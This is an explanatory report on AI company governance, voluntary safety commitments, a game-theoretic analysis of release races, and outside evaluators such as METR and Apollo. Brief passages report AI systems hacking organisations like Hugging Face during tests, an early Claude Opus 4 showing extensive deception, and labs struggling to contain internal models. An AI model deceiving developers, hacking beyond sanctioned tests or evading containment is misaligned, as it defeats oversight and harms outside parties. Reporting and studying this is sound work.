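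The foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them, regardless of the size of its stake. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that can vote for directors. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, which is a stricter duty than directors of public benefit corporations normally have.

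The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and see the information its directors receive. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped or delayed a release, he declined to say because its proceedings are confidential.

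A bigger weakness is that the two boards overlap. The attorneys general required only that, within a year, two foundation directors, including Kolter, not also sit on the company's board. Most of the foundation's directors can therefore help run the company they are meant to control. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the critic Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board tried to and failed, which does little to refute him. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, was more positive about the mission-only rule, which it called a critical foundation for the other safeguards.

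OpenAI's foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. He may hire experts to review the change, and the foundation must reimburse the reasonable cost. Members of a foundation board committee are available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company staff are available four times a year. The notice does not give him a veto, but he could use the three weeks to go to court. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, an expert quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to loosen these terms.

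### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, sued to undo the conversion. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the charity's purpose for profit, and Microsoft of helping them. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and an end to the for-profit structure.

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, PBS reported.

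Because the case was decided on a deadline, it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. It does show how awkward private enforcement can be. Musk knew the company well and could afford the lawyers, but he also owned a direct competitor, xAI, that would have benefited if he had won.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and made their new company a public benefit corporation from the start. They soon decided this was not enough, because that legal form lets directors put the public first but, as Anthropic explained in its account of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, leaves them accountable only to shareholders.

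Anthropic's solution was a trust whose members have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security and own no Anthropic shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes the trust's main power as the right to elect directors. The trust would elect a minority of the board at first and a majority over time.

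Under the first version, a large enough supermajority of investors could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors AI companies' safety practices, complained that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything that investors opposed. The Harvard law paper discussed in the Fortune article on OpenAI's future share sale still preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's, but said that neither company had resolved the underlying tension.

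The trust has five seats, and existing trustees fill any vacancy by majority vote. In October 2026 the members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair judging by these biographies, although trustees whose main job is to choose directors may need judgement about people more than technical knowledge.

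On paper, the trustees are fairly independent. They select each other, hold no shares and can replace most of the board. Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, wrote that they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the company's charter, they also receive advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. But the trust has no duty to publish anything. Days before Anthropic filed to sell shares, a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust's governing rules as undisclosed.

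### Five classes of share

Anthropic's October 2026 filing revealed much more about who would control the company after the share sale. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, kept the same basic arrangement of five classes:

| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
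| F | The seven co-founders, through one jointly held share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust, through one share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

(Confusingly, OpenAI uses the letter N for the shares that carry control, and Anthropic uses it for the ones that carry almost none.)

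The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most shareholder proposals. Four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share, so they can win these votes even if every other shareholder opposes them. When a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

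The founders' share of the vote far exceeds their stake in the company. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, so together they own roughly 9 per cent of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave them with less than 2 per cent of the company but still 50.1 per cent of the vote. Amazon and Google together owned 28 per cent just after the sale, according to figures in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but had no general vote.

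The founders' share does not cover the trust's four seats, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. If that is right, the power to override the trustees has moved from investors to the company's own managers and staff. That would remove the threat that worried AI Lab Watch, but it would also let the people whom the trust indirectly supervises overrule it by acting together.

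A founder leaves the voting group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, the Class F share disappears, and Class A shareholders would then elect the three general directors by themselves. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, since it would still choose four directors and no founders' bloc could overrule it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would also start to serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace the board.

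### A disputed release

Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model that some directors believe is too dangerous. The trustees cannot forbid the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management. The executives make the decision unless the board steps in.

Two of the three directors outside the trust's control are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. If all three support the release, the trust's four directors can stop it only by voting together, 4 to 3. One of those four seats was still vacant in early October, five months after its occupant had resigned, so even a united vote by the other three would only have tied, 3 to 3. Under the charter in force at that time, the chief executive broke ties, so the person proposing the release could have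 approved it.

If one of the trust's directors sided with the executives, the trustees could remove that director and elect a replacement, provided they acted before the model was released. Once the board had voted 4 to 3 to stop the release, Amazon, Google and the public shareholders could not reverse the decision, and neither could the founders alone. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders would need the employees' support, and employees with valuable shares might well want the release. The employees could also threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

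The same dispute would go differently at OpenAI, where the foundation's safety committee could halt the release however the company's directors voted. But the foundation's board created the committee and could change its powers, as long as it gave the attorneys general advance notice. Since most of that board can also sit on the company's board, some of the directors the committee overruled could then vote on whether to weaken it.

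### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the specific purpose in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company must also report to shareholders on its progress at least every two years, but it need not publish the report or let an outsider verify it.

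Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom than those of an ordinary company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, uses Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). As directors of an ordinary company, Twitter's board could hardly refuse Musk's generous offer, even if they thought he would be a poor steward of public debate. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have taken that worry into account.

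The law leaves directors free to protect the public but does little to oblige them to. The company's public purpose does not give them a duty to outsiders, so a person harmed by an AI model cannot sue them for failing to balance competing interests. Only shareholders can, and they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares in a private company or, in a listed company, the lower of 2 per cent or $2 million worth.

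Anthropic's share sale therefore made such a suit far easier to bring. At the offer price, 2 per cent of the company was worth about $30 billion, while $2 million bought roughly 24,100 shares. A pension fund or wealthy individual that thought Anthropic was reckless could now afford to sue.

Winning such a lawsuit would be much harder. Judges will accept the balance directors strike if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. Any damages would normally go to the company, not to the shareholder who sued. Most people buy shares to make money, so few have a reason to complain that a company put profit ahead of the public. Only a handful of public benefit corporations are listed, all of them much smaller than Anthropic, so courts have had few chances to interpret the duty.

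### Ordinary corporations and xAI

Google, Microsoft and Meta develop AI inside ordinary corporations. Their directors can still pay for safety work or delay a model if they believe it serves the company in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess such decisions. But the directors have no additional duty to the public. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a suit by a Meta shareholder, James McRitchie, who argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage the company does to the wider economy, in which most of its shareholders also invest. The judge held that the directors' duty was to promote the value of Meta itself.

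Founders control two of these companies. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15 per cent of its shares, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of the votes at Google's parent. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give it more independence. Google ended the talks in 2021.

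Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC later reported that it had dropped that status by May 2024, around the time of Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public mission. The company now belongs to SpaceX, where special shares give Musk extra votes. No foundation or trust chooses its directors.

### Founder control

Founders with a majority of the votes can turn down money. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, reports that Anthropic has chosen not to build image and video generators, despite their commercial appeal, to save computing power for research and safety. Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Directors of an ordinary company could make the same choices, but they would have to worry about shareholders voting them out at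 the next election. Giving founders the votes makes the company safer if they care more about catastrophic risks than the average investor does.

That depends on the founders, though, and they have a large financial stake in the company. At the offer price, each of Anthropic's seven founders had shares worth about $20 billion, or $4 billion after the promised donations. They face the same rivals and computing bills whether or not investors can vote. Investors who cannot remove them for being too careful also cannot remove them for being reckless.

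Shareholders sometimes ask for more caution. At Meta, activist investors tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings. The company resisted, and the investors could not win a vote because Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety.

Anthropic's trust is supposed to guard against this danger, and it is a stronger check than anything at Meta. But existing trustees choose new ones, and Anthropic has used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the board committee that receives advance notice of their choices. The employees who could help overrule the trust work for the founders. Because OpenAI began as a charity, two elected officials can take it to court on the public's behalf if it abandons its mission. No official has that role at Anthropic, which was never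 a charity.

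## Do voluntary safety commitments hold under competition?

Frontier developers have made most of their safety promises voluntarily, some jointly to governments and others in their own policies. Keeping such a promise can be much harder than making it, because the company may have to hold back a model while a rival sells one.

### The 2023 pledges and the Seoul commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. These included testing models before release, partly with outside experts; guarding unreleased model weights against theft; and publishing what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text they agreed to, states that the companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came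 into force.

The law firm Slaughter and May noted in its commentary *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies already tested their models, and that the pledge didn't specify what the testing would involve or who would do it. This makes the pledge hard to break, because each company can decide for itself what counts as a test.

Sixteen companies, this time including xAI, made more demanding commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep severe risks below the limits it had set.

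Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks when companies signed the Seoul commitments. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs by the deadline the commitments set. xAI produced a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to finish it. The commitments probably got some companies to write policies that they would otherwise have put off. But writing a policy doesn't delay a product, so the published policies are weak evidence that any of these companies would hold back a product when its policy required it.

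### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defines a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter filters against misuse and better protection against theft. If it could not add them in time, it would pause development and deployment.

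Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, describes how that exception grew. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version onwards, in place by late 2024, it could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate.

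Anthropic also adjusted smaller requirements. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year, including a round of tests that it finished three days late. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, eight days before it released its first model under the third safety level, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been, but a requirement restrains a company less if the company can change it shortly before it applies.

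On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Pause, unless the exception applied | No promise to pause |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Protection against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
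| Safeguards for future models | Tiers for two levels ahead | Specified for the next level only |
| Safety goals | No public roadmap | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap, with non-binding goals |
| Overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models |

Anthropic kept the officer who oversees compliance, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a yearly outside check of whether it had followed its main procedures. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

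Anthropic may sometimes go ahead with a model partly because rivals' models already create much of the same risk. When it does, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. An outsider must review a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has redacted the report heavily. In April 2026 Anthropic improved on this by letting the trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers, so management no longer has sole control over who checks its reasoning.

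### Anthropic's reasons and GovAI's reply

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite partly by the difficulty of knowing when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low. But this doesn't prove that the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had also shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which says security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

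The company argued mainly that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also worried that expensive requirements gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold.

Williams and Freund accept much of this, though their first reaction was negative. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but few people will react that way to a report in which Anthropic admits the risk is high and carries on. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. They fear other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what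 to redact.

Williams and Freund's defence compares three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own reasoning would have put less careful companies in the lead. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk its model added. Or it could have admitted that it would probably not pause, and published more about the danger. Williams and Freund prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

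This argument is more persuasive about honesty than about safety. Anthropic says the old policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, so at least some of the requirements affected its work. Anthropic could also have been honest in other ways. Williams and Freund suggest it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability.

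The change has already mattered. In November 2026, days after the outside evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, the company stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Under version 3.0, this commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap. Under the previous version, a model at a similar level would have required protection against theft by states. (Anthropic based its statement on the models it expected to build, not on current ones, so the older requirement might not have applied yet.)

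### What OpenAI and Google allow themselves

OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. Since April 2025, the company has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's wording is looser. In its February 2025 framework, it warned that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

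OpenAI's conditions are better because the public would at least learn that it had lowered its standards. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and it usually can't see enough of a rival's safeguards to know whether they are comparable to its own. If every developer has such an exception, the least careful one can lead the others to lower their standards.

Both companies have faced accusations that they broke their commitments. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high, and the group read the framework as requiring models with that rating to have protections against deceiving or sabotaging their developers. OpenAI replied that the framework required these protections only when such a model could also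 act on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a short report on the model's safety. Sixty British politicians later signed a letter accusing it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept its promises, and it had called the first release experimental. Millions of people could use the model by then, so the label seems a poor reason for the wait.

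An accusation about OpenAI's testing is more serious than the disputes about wording and paperwork. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report based on company emails. According to the report, OpenAI executives called for faster testing of models, and the company ignored staff concerns about security months before its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If that is accurate, pressure from management weakened a safety check. Showing that competition was the cause would still require evidence about the executives' reasons.

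### Scorecards

Several groups have tried to grade the companies more systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about the 2023 pledges. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret.

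The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff gathered public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, covering 35 indicators. Eight outside experts then graded each company in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and openness. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only how well a company identifies, measures and controls its risks.

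| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

The two assessments mostly rank the companies in the same order, but Google is well ahead of Meta on the broad index and slightly behind it on risk management. No company scored above a D in the index for its plans to control AI far more capable than people. These grades depend on disclosure, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which removed a promise and added reports, and so could raise or lower the company's grade.

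### A game of delay

Game theory can help explain why companies that sincerely prefer safety might still rush. Suppose two companies each have a new model and must choose whether to release it now or delay for safety work. If both delay, each gets a payoff of 3. If both release, each gets 2. If one releases alone, it gets 4 by taking customers from the other, which gets 1. The first number in each cell is the payoff to company A:

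| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B delays, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by delaying. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both release and get 2, although each would get 3 if both delayed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to delay doesn't help, because each company would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

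A penalty can change that. If a company that releases without the safety work expects to lose *p* through fines, lawsuits or a damaged reputation, its payoff from releasing is 4 − *p* when the rival delays and 2 − *p* when the rival also releases. The payoffs from delaying are still 3 and 1, so delaying is better in both cases once *p* is above 1. But *p* is an expected penalty, so if a regulator caught only one offender in ten, a fine alone would have to be above 10.

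A public promise can create a penalty of this kind, since people will think less of a company that breaks it. But the company can change the promise instead, so the penalty it faces will never be larger than the penalty for changing it. Anthropic lost some people's trust in February 2026, but its share sale nine months later still set a record.

Now suppose that releasing alone yields only 2.5, perhaps because customers distrust a rushed product. A company that expects its rival to delay should now delay too, because 3 is more than 2.5. A company that expects its rival to release should still release. Both companies delaying and both releasing are stable outcomes, and the companies can reach the better one, in which both delay, if each is confident enough that the other will delay. If *q* is the chance that the rival delays, delaying yields 1 + 2*q* on average and releasing yields 2 + 0.5*q*,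 so delaying is better when *q* is more than two-thirds. In this game, an inspector with no power to punish could be enough, provided that each company believed the inspector's reports about the other.

Repetition can also help in the original game. Suppose each company delays every new model unless the other has cheated, in which case it releases early from then on. Cheating earns 4 once and 2 in each later round, while continuing to delay earns 3 in every round. Both companies keep the promise if each cares about the next round at least half as much as the present one. The promise fails if companies cannot detect cheating, or if one of them believes that the next model will win the race outright and later rounds will not matter.

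### Which game are the companies in?

What a company does when it is confident that its rival is delaying a release helps show whether voluntary commitments can hold. If the company also waits, assurance that rivals will wait may be enough. If it releases to get ahead, probably only a penalty would stop it. A race between two companies doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because under either one a company releases when it expects its rival to release. Companies are rarely confident that a rival is waiting, partly because developers seldom know one another's plans.

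Knowing how much a lead is worth would also help to settle the question. If customers switch back within weeks when a rival catches up, the payoff from releasing alone may be closer to 2.5. If a company can use its new model to build the next one faster, a small lead could grow, raising the payoff towards 4 or beyond. The recent acceleration at Anthropic is a reason to worry that the payoff is rising.

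Companies' own statements are less informative. Williams and Freund read version 3.0 as meaning that Anthropic will go beyond its basic safeguards only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. That makes sense for a company that needs assurance, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have a reason to make this offer, since it would like its rival to wait.

### The September 2026 accord

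On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all caused outrage by admitting that their AI had hacked other organisations during supposedly controlled tests. The signers promised internal controls on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, a team to monitor them, an independent external auditor and a committee of directors to consider the auditor's reports.

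Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of what it calls for or had previously promised to.

Mark Zuckerberg appears to have been the accord's main author. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports from Semafor and Politico that he came up with the idea and circulated a draft, and that administration officials and Nvidia's chief executive helped shape the text. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 pledges, sent senior figures to the lunch but did not sign. A company that writes the terms of its own oversight clearly has influence, but it is less clear whether this weakened oversight, because Trump promised the same day that he would "never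 stifle" the technology and might not have agreed to anything stricter.

The accord had no deadlines for two months, until the companies agreed on dates on 3 December with the White House's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company must hire an auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

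The accord barely changes the game. Without penalties, it leaves *p* almost where it was. It could raise *q* if each company learned what auditors had found at its rivals, but each company will hire its own auditors, who will report to its own directors. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". Musk complained that they had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework. Mutual inspection would be more useful than Musk suggests, since competitors have good reason to look for cheating, but nothing the companies have announced would allow it.

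The administration's other voluntary arrangement is even harder to judge. In August 2026, leading developers agreed to let the government review frontier models under a shared framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials do not plan to publish that framework, so the public can't check whether companies are keeping their commitments.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

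On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay is meant to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

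Anthropic's safety policy did not require the delay. In April the company had clarified only that it remained free to pause. A company that delays alone gets the worst payoff in both versions of the game, so the simple model must be missing or misstating something in this case. Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable asset, which would offset some of the loss from delaying. Its rivals may also have been slowing down. In September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model at all.

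The delay may also have been a small sacrifice. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which probably explains part of the difference. If the estimate is right, the delay added little safety, and Anthropic's willingness to accept it is weak evidence that it would accept a long one. The stop on general releases could be a harder test, because it has no end date and the company needs revenue to pay for its computing.

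Six days before the announcement, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had struggled to contain or control some of these models in internal tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

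The game treats release as the dangerous step, so it doesn't account for Anthropic's last point. Some employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that did so would seem to its customers to be waiting, but it could still use the models to speed up its research. Its rivals can see its product launches but not what it runs internally, so even a real delay in release gives them little assurance.

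### The dispute over Anthropic's strategy

A week before the Axios report, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's organisers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the company's February decision to drop the promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so their reasons for signing probably differed.

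Anthropic still holds the position it gave in February, that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. The disagreement is about how Anthropic's presence in the race affects its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and governments later drew on these policies when they wrote laws, which supports Anthropic's position. But a strong competitor also gives the others a reason to hurry, and any of them could use Anthropic's argument to justify continuing.

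The argument also implies that Anthropic should want rules that bind its rivals as well as itself. In March 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to obtain such rules than its own reasoning implied it should, although they recognised that the political climate made this difficult.

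## Can outside evaluators and researchers report freely on AI companies?

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to examine the models it runs internally, and the developer usually reserves the right to remove confidential material from their reports. University researchers mostly work without this access. They seldom need a developer's approval to publish, but many depend on AI companies for grants, computing power or their next job.

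### METR and Apollo Research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who train and use them. Both have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

Outside evaluators and researchers cannot insist on seeing an unreleased model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three without the developers' involvement. Those three all covered Chinese models whose weights anyone could download. METR sometimes tests other models independently after release, but it needs an invitation to test them before release.

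METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It does accept what it calls significant free tokens, meaning free use of the companies' models, for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. METR could probably manage without this form of payment. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which would buy a lot of access to public models. However much money it has, METR still needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so developers have more influence over it through access than through payment.

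Apollo's pre-release test results often reach the public through the developer's system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests, so the developer controls where and how prominently they appear. Anthropic has still published at least one very unflattering result. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 disclosed that Apollo had advised against deploying an early version, even internally, because it found so much deception. Anthropic trained the model further before release and never sold the version Apollo had warned about.

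### Donors with shares in Anthropic

In September 2026 the critic Bass (2026) alleged that METR was effectively on Anthropic's payroll, arguing that its funders depend on more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock held by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. But METR's published list of donors does not name Good Ventures, and indirect funding from an Anthropic shareholder would not amount to payment by Anthropic.

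A more modest complaint, that evaluators take money from donors with ties to the industry, is harder to dismiss. METR lists gifts recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. Apollo received early funding from Open Philanthropy, which mostly gave away money from Moskovitz, another investor in that round. Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from people who were close to the industry early on, so an evaluator that refused all of it would have far fewer donors to ask.

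It is also unclear what such a donor would want an evaluator to find. A report that Anthropic's models are improving unusually fast may alarm the public, but it is good news for shareholders. Readers therefore have only weak grounds to infer leniency from the financial ties or independence from an alarming report.

### The assessment of Anthropic

METR's most ambitious study of a single company looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times, reviewed data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use, and saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

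*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made roughly 23 months of progress, at the old pace, in a year.

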